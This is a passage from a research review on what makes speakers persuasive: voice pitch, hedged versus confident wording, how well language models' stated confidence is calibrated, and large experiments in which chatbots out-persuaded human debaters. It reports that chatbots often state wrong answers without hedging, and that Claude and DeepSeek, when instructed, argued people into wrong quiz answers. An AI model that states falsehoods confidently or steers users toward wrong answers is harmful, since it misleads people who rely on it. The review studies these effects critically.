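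Some evidence comes from real elections. Klofstad and colleagues describe an analysis of US presidential debates from 1960 to 2000 in which candidates with lower voices won a larger share of the popular vote, though it covers few elections. They also describe a study of the 2012 US House elections in which candidates with lower voices did better against male opponents, even after controlling for campaign spending, incumbency and the district's ideology. Mental Floss' *Voters Like Candidates With Lower Voices, Scientists Find* reports that the sample was 796 candidates and that men who faced women were more likely to win if they had higher voices. These studies are observational, so the pattern may partly reflect other differences between the candidates. In Scientific American's *Sounds Like a Winner*, the researchers say that a candidate's voice is unlikely to override voters' views on policy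 and party.

*Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences* (Cinar and Kıbrıs, 2023) reports an online experiment that measured how much closer to a voter's policy position a higher-voiced candidate had to be to cancel out a lower-voiced rival's advantage. The lower voice helped more in contests between men, but cancelling its advantage took a larger policy difference in contests between women. The first finding conflicts with the 2015 experiment, in which participants preferred lower voices more strongly when the speakers were women.

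The preference for lower voices isn't universal either. Bowern, Kage and colleagues (2023), in *Voter responses to female candidates' voice pitch*, found that voters in Japan did not systematically prefer female politicians with lower voices. *Preference for Leaders with Masculine Voices Holds* reports that women showed no preference between higher and lower male voices in an imaginary school-board election. A developer who gave a chatbot a deep voice because of the American experiments could easily find that it doesn't have the same effect elsewhere.

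### Synthetic voices

Men and women who argue for a cause often differ in both voice and rhetoric, so studies of human speakers struggle to separate the effects of the two. With AI speakers, researchers can change the voice, like an avatar's face, while keeping the model the same. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people had phone conversations with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. All the agents had the same prompt, and the researchers randomly gave each one a male-sounding or a female-sounding voice.

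However, the agents may not have used identical words despite sharing a prompt, because they replied to what people said, and people may have spoken differently to a male voice than to a female one. The experiment also compares voices by apparent gender, so it doesn't show what vocal confidence adds. That would require comparing a firm and a hesitant delivery of the same sentences.

*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) examines female synthetic speech in Mandarin for "deceptive patterns", a term from software design for features that steer users towards choices they might not otherwise make. If Van Zant and Berger's results also apply to synthetic speech, telling listeners that a voice is synthetic and is trying to sell them something might lower their trust in the message without weakening the effect of the delivery.

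### Certain and hedged wording

Researchers call speech "powerless" if it is full of hedges, hesitations and tag questions such as "aren't they?", and "powerful" if it has few of them. The terms come from courtroom research in the 1970s, which found that witnesses seemed more credible when they gave the same testimony in the powerful style. Van Zant and Berger describe a similar result from an advertising experiment, in which the claim that a brand of shoes is good for you was less persuasive with "aren't they?" at the end. This may be because the tag question sounds weak, or because it makes the sales pitch more obvious.

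Ordinary people don't seem to be good at putting confidence into words, even when they want to persuade. In one experiment, Van Zant and Berger asked some speakers to write their recommendation persuasively and others just to write it. Those asked to persuade used no more words of certainty than the others. They used slightly more tentative words (4.0% of the text compared with 2.7%), although that difference could be due to chance. Their texts were no more persuasive, but the same speakers did sound more confident when they read aloud.

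A hedge can mean that the speaker lacks confidence or that the future is hard to predict. "I'm not sure, but I think rents will fall" suggests a speaker who doesn't know much, while "There's a 70% chance that rents will fall" may come from someone who has studied the question closely. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested the two kinds of hedge separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice before forecasting an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one result was "more likely" than another.

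According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, participants disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably". But when they had to choose between two advisers, most leaned towards the one whose advice included uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later had people choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one of the studies, people were at least somewhat more likely to choose the adviser's forecast if it came with a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value.

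These findings seem to contradict the experiments with the stock advisers, in which students preferred the one who gave bolder probabilities. Perhaps this is because both of those advisers used numbers, so the bolder one appeared to have better information about the same stocks. In the later studies, an adviser who predicted an uncertain event without qualification may have seemed to be overlooking an obvious risk. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly. The safest practical conclusion is that a speaker loses little by stating real uncertainty if the statement is precise and the speaker seems to know the subject.

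The grammar of a confident claim also affects its credibility. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, report that "I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain". A speaker who says "I am certain" is describing a state of mind, which might be mistaken, while "It is certain" presents the certainty as a fact about the world. A speaker can go further and not mention certainty at all, as in "rent caps lower rents".

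### Vague promises and admitted doubt

Politicians can also be vague without sounding unsure. A candidate can promise to "get rents under control" in a confident voice without saying how far or how fast. In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) ran survey experiments that varied how precisely candidates stated their positions. On average, vagueness did not put voters off, and it may even have attracted them.

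Suppose a voter wants the law to cap yearly rent rises at 3%. One candidate promises a cap of 5%, and a rival promises one "between 3% and 7%". If every value in that range is equally likely, the rival's cap will also be 2 percentage points from what the voter wants, on average. A voter who dislikes risk will prefer the precise candidate, while one who doesn't mind risk has no reason to. If the rival belongs to the voter's own party, the voter may assume that the cap will be 3%. Tomz and Van Houweling found that voters were optimistic in this way about vague candidates from their own party, but not correspondingly pessimistic about vague candidates from the other party.

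Vagueness doesn't always help a candidate. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas ran a survey experiment on Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care before the 2020 US presidential election. The ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading rivals for the Democratic nomination, and among some participants it hurt her compared with Elizabeth Warren. It also made participants view her less favourably relative to Donald Trump. Harris was a real candidate competing with well-known rivals on a prominent issue, so participants may have been less free to read their own hopes into her position.

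Openly admitting doubt, as in "I don't know whether this will work", differs from leaving a plan unclear. There seems to be little direct evidence on how voters respond when a candidate does this. The nearest research concerns health authorities. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) describes their task as expressing scientific uncertainty while still helping people to make informed decisions. A candidate, however, is trying to beat a rival who may be willing to sound certain. The advice experiments suggest that voters might accept "somewhere between 2% and 5%" more readily than "I'm not sure", but their participants were choosing whose forecast to trust, not whom to elect.

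### Which cues survive in plain text

People can recognise who knows more even from written text, which has no loudness or pitch. Pulford and colleagues repeated the shape task with 78 students, some talking face to face and others typing to each other from separate rooms. They expected the face-to-face pairs to do better, but found no reliable difference. Overall, the better-informed partner prevailed in 85% of trials. With only 39 pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but students clearly didn't need to hear or see their partner to recognise who knew more.

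The typed conversations were very short, and the students rarely discussed how sure they were. Instead, they seem to have relied on who proposed an answer first. Across both settings, a student with strong evidence answered first in 73% of trials. Students who often answered first also tended to be more persuasive, even when their evidence was weak. Answering first was a useful cue because students who knew less tended to hold back. A chatbot almost always answers first because the user has asked it a question, so the cue does not help there.

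Hedges, flat assertions, probabilities, ranges and vagueness all survive in text. Readers may find confidence easier to discount when it is expressed in words. Van Zant and Berger cite earlier research in which people discounted verbal claims of confidence from an obviously biased source but remained open to confidence in the same source's manner. Readers can also quote "I am certain" back to the person who wrote it, which is harder to do with a firm tone of voice.

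Lacking a voice doesn't put a chatbot at a disadvantage against people who are also typing, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that models out-persuaded expert humans in text. But readers who have learned from other people how much to trust a firm "yes" may trust a chatbot's "yes" just as much. That is reasonable only if the model hedges when it is likely to be wrong, as well-calibrated people do.

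## Confident wording in language models and whether it persuades

Chatbots often state wrong answers without a hedge. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave several chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them for details such as the headline, date and publisher. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, report that in this test ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its replies, and never declined to answer. Even if all those hedges were in wrong answers, about eight in nine wrong answers had none.

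Post-training is probably part of the reason chatbots sound confident. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which reward models scored plain statements above statements with an added "I'm certain", and gave hedged statements negative scores. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to state answers without "I think" or "I'm certain".

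The role a chatbot plays also changes how much it hedges. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in several imaginary settings. With no role, most models expressed no uncertainty, or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. When the models answered as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both ways. Since the questions didn't change, the extra hedging came from the role rather than from any change in the models' knowledge. People also hedge more when they talk to a superior, but a listener can usually see who is talking to whom. A chatbot user who can't read the system prompt can't tell whether a hedge reflects politeness or doubt.

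### Wording and internal confidence

Researchers estimate a model's internal confidence in two main ways. One is to read the probability the model assigned to its answer, such as 46% for option C in a multiple-choice question. The other is to ask the same question many times and count how many of the new answers agree with the first. If eight out of ten agree, the model's estimated confidence is 80%. Either estimate can be high when the answer is wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

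Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used repeated answers to test whether hedges have stable meanings. They studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions, and calculated the average internal confidence that went with each hedge for each model and set. The test was lenient, because a model could use "perhaps" quite differently from people and still pass if it did so consistently.

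The hedges' meanings were fairly consistent within one set of questions but less so between sets. When Liu and Cohan used the average for each hedge to predict GPT-5's confidence, they were off by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 26 points on questions from a different set. Predictions were less accurate on a different set for all 13 models. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so a reader could infer little from a change from "possibly" to "probably".

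Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set to the next, but much of that consistency came from the answers without a hedge. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left those answers out. A reader can therefore learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

The confidence that models put into words can also match their accuracy less closely than their internal probabilities do. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 versions of openly available models in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, internal probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by hedged wording and then written percentages. Models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages, though the gap with French was too small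 to be sure of. In a smaller test with open-ended questions, wording did slightly better than the probabilities, but both missed the actual accuracy by about half the scale.

Even a perfectly calibrated chatbot may not help users tell which answers to doubt. For example, a chatbot that is right 75% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it added "I'm 75% sure" to every answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' confidence signals only partly separate right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one typically has the higher confidence 70% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper calculates that to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, a model would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. A chatbot whose hedges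 matched its internal confidence would therefore still hedge many correct answers and state some wrong ones firmly.

### How much readers rely on confident answers

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how often models' confident answers are wrong and how often people rely on confident answers. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 exam-style questions in each of five languages. Because chatbots rarely indicate confidence unless prompted, the researchers showed the models ten sample answers, half expressing certainty and half expressing doubt. Crowdworkers then sorted GPT-4o's expressions of certainty and doubt into weak, moderate and strong, and software trained on their judgments sorted those from the Llama models.

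The models partly followed the habits of each language's speakers. In Japanese, whose speakers hedge a lot, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak. Strong phrases made up 42% of the total in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in that language and 30 in English. Below each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The table combines the two halves of the study. The last two rows show the reliance rate multiplied by the error rate, which estimates the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the reader relies on it anyway.

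| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who relied on a strong opening | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strong answers that were wrong, GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strong answers that were wrong, Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Estimated risk, GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Estimated risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

Bilingual participants relied more on Japanese phrases than on English ones at every level of confidence, including hedges, so extra hedging did not protect Japanese readers. Where hedging is a normal part of speech, people seem to treat a hedge as politeness and rely on the statement anyway.

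The estimates in the last two rows are rough. They multiply error rates from exam questions by reliance rates from geography trivia, and assume that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. That assumption suits the experiment, where participants saw only opening words, but a real reader sees the whole answer and may notice a mistake. "Over-reliance" is also a harsh word for GPT-4o's English figures. Its strongly worded answers were right 89% of the time, and looking things up takes effort, so relying on two thirds of them does not seem reckless. The label fits the small Llama model much better. The real danger seems to be that participants had no way of knowing which sort of model they were dealing with, since a weak model can use the same phrases as a good one.

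Strong phrases were also a better sign of accuracy in some models than in others. GPT-4o got about 19% of the English questions wrong overall, but 11% of those it answered with a strong phrase. The larger Llama model got about 33% wrong overall and 36% wrong when it used a strong phrase, so its strong phrases didn't indicate greater accuracy.

Readers from different countries disagree about how confident a phrase sounds. Terranova and colleagues asked seven to ten people per language to judge 80 answers with varying degrees of certainty. Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the doubtful phrases than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers heard less in the firm ones. The sample was small and each group judged phrases in its own language, but the result seems somewhat at odds with the finding that people relied more on Japanese phrases than on English ones. Perhaps a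 reader can think a speaker sounds unsure and still decide to rely on the answer.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence with the model's in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right without seeing the model's internal confidence. The researchers call the difference between readers' estimates and the model's internal confidence the calibration gap. In their illustration, a model has 46% confidence in its answer, while a reader who sees only the explanation has 95%. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much worse readers are than the model's internal confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones.

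Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right, partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A reader who expected the accuracy chatbots have on everyday questions would have guessed too high even if the wording had no effect.

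In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues did vary the wording. They had the models write explanations at three levels of certainty and three lengths. Readers were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded more certain or was longer, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. Readers evidently do respond to a chatbot's hedges, but chatbots usually leave them out or use them at the wrong moments.

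### A quiz with money at stake

People who believe a confident answer about geography have accepted information without anyone trying to persuade them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate attempts to persuade people of quiz answers. They recruited 1,242 people online, of whom 888 took a ten-question quiz and 354 worked as persuaders. Each question had two possible answers and concerned trivia, a common illusion or a forecast. A computer randomly assigned quiz takers to work alone, chat with a human persuader or chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

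For each question, the persuader was told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, again at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders had argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

The outcome was compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader argued for.

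| Persuader argued for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Either answer (overall) | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Compliance overstates persuasion, because many people would have picked the right answer without any help. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy was 15.1 percentage points lower than that when Claude argued for the wrong answer, and 7.8 points lower when a human did. Arguments for the right answer raised accuracy by 12.2 points when they came from Claude and by 7.8 when they came from a human. Over the ten questions, Claude was clearly more persuasive than humans whether arguing for right or wrong answers, though the gap narrowed as the quiz went on.

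### From maximizers to compliance, step by step

To find out why, Liu and colleagues counted three kinds of words in the persuaders' messages: hedges, boosters that strengthen a claim ("deeply"), and maximizers that push it to the extreme ("completely"). For each kind, they calculated a density, the number of such words relative to the length of the text. They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another occurs through a third variable.

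The first step compares Claude's writing with the human persuaders', and Claude's maximizer density was 0.15 higher. In the second step, a one-unit higher density was associated with 10.4 more points of compliance. Multiplying 0.15 by 10.4 gives about 1.5 points (the researchers report 1.53, using unrounded numbers, with a margin of error from 0.8 to 2.8). Maximizers would thus account for about a fifth of Claude's 7.6-point lead.

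The same procedure gave less impressive results for the other features.

| Feature of the messages | Claude compared with humans | Linked to compliance? | Estimated contribution, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizers | More | Yes | 1.5 |
| Boosters | Fewer | No | 0.1 |
| Hedges | Fewer | No | −0.4 |
| Number of words | More | Yes, weakly | 6.5 |
| Positive tone | About the same | Yes | −0.2 |

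Persuaders who hedged less did not win more compliance, which is surprising if people simply trust whoever sounds surer. Boosters made no difference either. The case that confident wording explains Claude's lead therefore rests on a single group of words.

Length may well have mattered more than maximizers. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while human persuaders wrote 14. When Liu and colleagues put all five features into one analysis, maximizers contributed 1.4 points and length 4.8. The estimate for length was so imprecise that it could have been zero (its margin ran from −1.4 to 10.9). Only maximizers passed the statistical test, because the researchers could measure their smaller contribution more precisely.

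In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. On the types of question common to both studies, participants gave the answer DeepSeek argued for 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for human persuaders, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was reliably more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong answers (34.7% to 28.2%).

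In the mediation analysis, maximizers again made a positive contribution, of 1.6 points, and this time boosters added another 1.0. To reconcile these gains with the overall result, the analysis assigned a negative effect to other, unmeasured features of DeepSeek's messages. Those features may have reduced compliance, but the estimates would look the same if maximizers were only correlated with compliance and did not cause it. The comparison is weak in any case, because the human persuaders came from the first study and quiz takers were not randomly assigned between them and DeepSeek.

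The Claude analysis also has a problem with randomization. A computer randomly chose who talked to Claude, so the first step of the mediation is sound, but nobody randomly chose which quiz takers would read "definitely", so the second step is only a correlation. Agreement could even lead to the maximizer, rather than the other way around. For example, a quiz taker might write "I was thinking B", and a persuader who wants B might reply "Absolutely!" The result for tone hints at this, because chats with a more positive tone also ended in more compliance, as we would expect if the quiz taker and persuader already agreed.

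The word lists are also crude. "It is completely false that Sydney is the capital" and "I completely understand your doubts" each contain one maximizer, but only the first expresses certainty about the answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they counted words without regard to context, that maximizers may be a proxy for some other feature of the text, and that they had not planned the analysis in advance. In their abstract, they write only that conviction "may" explain the effect, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

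### The opposite pattern on policy questions

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the same three kinds of words (maximizers, boosters and hedges) in their own experiments, in which models out-persuaded human experts on policy issues in the UK. The models used fewer of each than the human persuaders did. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' advantage.

The two studies differ on who uses more maximizers, but much less on whether maximizers persuade. Suppose a model's maximizer density is 0.1 lower than a human's and maximizers work exactly as well as Liu and colleagues estimated. The difference would then contribute −0.1 × 10.4, or about −1 point, to the model's lead. The model would be ahead despite using fewer maximizers, and adjusting for them would slightly increase its lead. The result from Hackenburg and colleagues therefore rules out maximizers as the source of the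 models' advantage in those conversations, but a few more might still have helped.

Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal, including the task. In the quiz, a persuader limited to 14 words on a trivia question may have little to offer beyond "it's definitely B". That can be useful information, because the persuader may know the answer. No one simply knows whether the government should cap rents, and readers have their own views and values, so "definitely" is weaker evidence on that question. The persuader also has more room there to give reasons.

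The studies also used different models. Liu and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, while Hackenburg and colleagues tested six mostly newer models from four companies and prompted them to persuade by supplying information. A model prompted this way may rarely use words like "totally". The evidence doesn't show whether the newer models or the prompt caused the difference.

The human persuaders in the quiz study were ordinary online workers, while those in the 2026 study included championship debaters and professional canvassers, who may well have learned to sound sure of themselves. If so, models could rank above the first group and below the second without any change in their own style.

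Counting words also misses the most confident style, the plain statement. "Rent caps lower rents" has no hedge, booster or maximizer, so it would score zero on all three lists. Yet Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on such plain answers from a chatbot even more than on strongly worded ones. Both persuasion studies found that models hedged less than people did, so models may have sounded surer in both, even where they used fewer maximizers. But neither study found that hedges explained the models' advantage.

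On balance, the 2026 result is better evidence about political persuasion because it comes from conversations about policy, with more models and stronger human opponents. It weakens the idea that models win because they use more words of conviction. The quiz result is better evidence about a chatbot that answers a factual question for someone who can't check the answer. Even there, the estimated contribution of confident wording is small and might not be causal.

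### The same claims at different levels of certainty

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) analyses real online debates in which the person who started the discussion confirms whether a reply changed their view. Assertive language was more strongly associated with persuasion among these people than among language models that judged the same replies. Even in a large sample, this correlation can't show that the wording itself persuades, because people who write assertively may also know more or argue better. Researchers sometimes use models as cheap stand-ins for human participants, and given this difference, a study of confident wording that did so would probably underestimate its effect on people.

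An experiment that kept the claims the same and changed only how certain they sounded would settle whether confident wording persuades. A few studies come close, including *Lost Before Translation* (2026), though it tested a different change. *Lost Before Translation* used two texts about artificial sweeteners, one hedged and one assertive, each in its original form and in the form it took after AI models had repeatedly passed it on. Readers found the AI versions more credible by between half a point and one point on a seven-point scale, whether the original was hedged or assertive. Something in the models' style made the texts sound more authoritative, but readers' intentions to act on them did not rise in proportion.

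In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed AI replies to 304 Americans. The replies stated low, medium or high confidence and gave little or much supporting detail, in all six combinations. Some concerned factual claims, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and others supported or opposed an opinion. Participants marked their belief on a slider from 0% to 100% before and after reading each reply. They could not choose 50%, so everyone had to take a side.

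Wu and colleagues measured both how far people's beliefs shifted and whether they switched sides. Detailed replies with medium confidence produced the largest changes overall. Highly confident replies also shifted beliefs, but led fewer people to switch sides. Replies with low confidence more often moved people further from the AI's position, frequently because people had misread which side the AI was on.

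Persuasiveness did not rise steadily with certainty. A reply could be too hesitant to have much effect, or even to be understood, or too sure to change an opponent's mind. This agrees with research on human advisers, in which people accepted precise statements of uncertainty from someone who seemed to know the subject. It doesn't fit well with a simple rule that the surest speaker is the most persuasive.

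The experiment has limits as a test of political persuasion. Participants read single replies and could not argue back. Each participant also saw every level of confidence in turn, so a hedged reply may have looked weaker beside a firm one than it would have on its own. Pooling factual claims with opinions could also hide a difference between the two that might explain why the quiz and the policy conversations produced different results.

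No published experiment seems to have varied only the confidence of a model's wording throughout a full conversation about policy, but one would be feasible. A model could draft each reply, and a second model could rewrite it in three versions with the same claims in the same order: "rents might fall", "rents will fall" and "rents will definitely fall". Each participant would get one version for the whole conversation, assigned by computer. The conversations would diverge as people replied, so researchers would have to check that the number and content of the claims stayed the same across versions. They could also run the experiment with a single fixed message, which would prevent this divergence.

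Such an experiment would have to be large. If the true effect of stronger wording were 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, researchers would need about 2,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This assumes that people's final answers vary around the value predicted from their first answer with a standard deviation of 20 points. With only a few hundred people in each group, researchers would most likely find no effect and could easily conclude, wrongly, that wording doesn't matter.

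The design could also vary whether the claims are true and whether the question has a checkable answer. If "definitely" made claims more persuasive about the capital of Kiribati but not about rent caps, both existing results could be right. If it increased the persuasiveness of false claims as much as that of true ones, readers would be taking certainty as a sign of knowledge the model doesn't have.

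## The volume of factual claims as a source of persuasion

A chatbot asked whether rent caps work may make a dozen factual claims in its first reply, such as the year a city introduced a cap and how far rents then fell. Each is a fact-checkable claim, meaning that someone could look it up and find it to be true or false. Claim density is the number of such claims a speaker makes in a conversation. It is much more closely correlated with the persuasiveness of language models than confident wording is.

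The main evidence comes from two large studies. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 British political issues. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. (The paper originally described all 76,977 as participants, which a February 2026 correction fixed.) GPT-4o then extracted 466,769 claims from the models' messages, and a version of it with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, GPT-4o's claim counts correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.87, and its accuracy ratings at 0.84.

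### What made models more persuasive

Post-training raised a model's persuasive effect by as much as 51%, though typical gains were smaller. The reward model, which chose among the chatbot's draft replies, added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for two openly available Llama models. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, it raised the smaller Llama from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone without a large company's resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot. For commercial models, which had already had extensive post-training, the reward model added an average of only 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8. Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations made no reliable difference.

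A developer's ordinary post-training also affected how persuasive a model was. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training would add 1.6 points.

Of the eight prompts, the one that asked for facts and evidence worked best. As described earlier, it was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views. Models may be bad at these techniques, so the result doesn't show that the techniques fail when people use them.

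Personalization had little effect. The researchers tried giving models the listener's opinion and reasons, training them on conversations that included personal details, and letting the reward model use those details to choose replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point.

The changes that increased persuasion also tended to increase the number of claims. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten with other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, with a margin of error from 0.09 to 0.99, so the link could be very weak or almost perfect. Across all the study's conditions, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects. For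 models that developers had post-trained themselves, it explained 75%.

The number of claims can't easily explain every gain in persuasion. With the reward model, the Llama models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those would add about 0.35 points, but the models' persuasive effect rose by 2.3 points. Either each extra claim had a far larger effect for those models, or the reward model was also selecting replies that were persuasive for other reasons.

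### Models against expert persuaders

People type slowly, so if volume matters, models should have an edge over even the best human arguers in a text chat. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the three experiments on attitudes, listeners discussed one of ten UK policies, typically for six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a model. All the models arguing about policy used the information prompt.

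The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted listeners' views, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the models shifted them.

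| Human persuaders | Number of people | Persuasive effect, in points | Models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments and found no good evidence that any of them beat the models' average. Models also won over more of the listeners who began by opposing the position. After talking to a model, 48% of these listeners supported it, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

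In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The model's prompt included an instruction to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but no version of the model used a different approach, so the experiment can't show that the facts caused the larger gifts.

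In the experiments, the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages. This probably held the human persuaders back, because it also stopped them from using prepared answers. A real campaign could give its volunteers a file of facts to paste from.

### Slowing the models down

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The researchers tried to close these gaps by coaching the debaters and slowing the models.

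Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the model that had beaten them, read its prompt, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the listener, and see what the model would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the models' lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 compares debaters with the models in the first experiment alone, while the 4.6 in the table uses the models' average over three experiments.)

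Slowing the models had a much larger effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues made them write messages of about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before sending each one, their lead over the coached debaters vanished (estimated difference 0.0 points, with a margin from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Listeners' ratings for strength of argument and for how much they felt they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by 6 to 7.

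This is the strongest evidence in either study, because a computer randomly assigned listeners to the slowed models. It shows that length and speed together produce the models' lead over debaters. It is less clear that the number of claims does, since the slowed models also explained less, gave fewer examples and made listeners wait a minute and a half before every reply. An experiment could test the effect of claims by holding length and speed constant and varying the number of claims, for instance by having the model explain three facts at length in one version and list twenty in another.

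The tie with the debaters is also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, so the coached debaters must have made only four or five. The slowed models made about 12 and did no better. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, people were 1.4 points ahead of models (with a margin from −0.1 to 3.0), or 0.9 points behind if the slowed models were left out. Neither difference is reliable. But a debater's claim may well have been more persuasive than a model's, perhaps because someone who can type only a few facts chooses them carefully.

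### What the 89% figure means

Across 13 conditions in the first two experiments, claim density explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This figure uses a logarithmic scale, on which going from 10 claims to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. Each of the 13 data points is an average over many conversations, and averaging removes most of the differences between individual listeners. The 89% therefore does not mean that claims explain nearly everything about who changes their mind.

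Suppose the 13 averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, while individual listeners vary around the average for their condition with a standard deviation of 20. The variance (the standard deviation squared) is then 9 between conditions and 400 within them, or 409 in total. The number of claims explains 89% of the 9, which is about 8. Explaining 89% of the variance between conditions therefore means explaining only 2% of the variance among individual listeners (8 ÷ 409).

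The 89% figure is also uncertain because it is based on only thirteen points. If the conditions were a random sample of possible ones, the margin of error would run from roughly 67% to 97%. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same 89% among human persuaders alone, but that calculation uses four groups, two of which are the debaters before and after coaching. With four points, two unrelated variables would fit a line that closely about 6% of the time.

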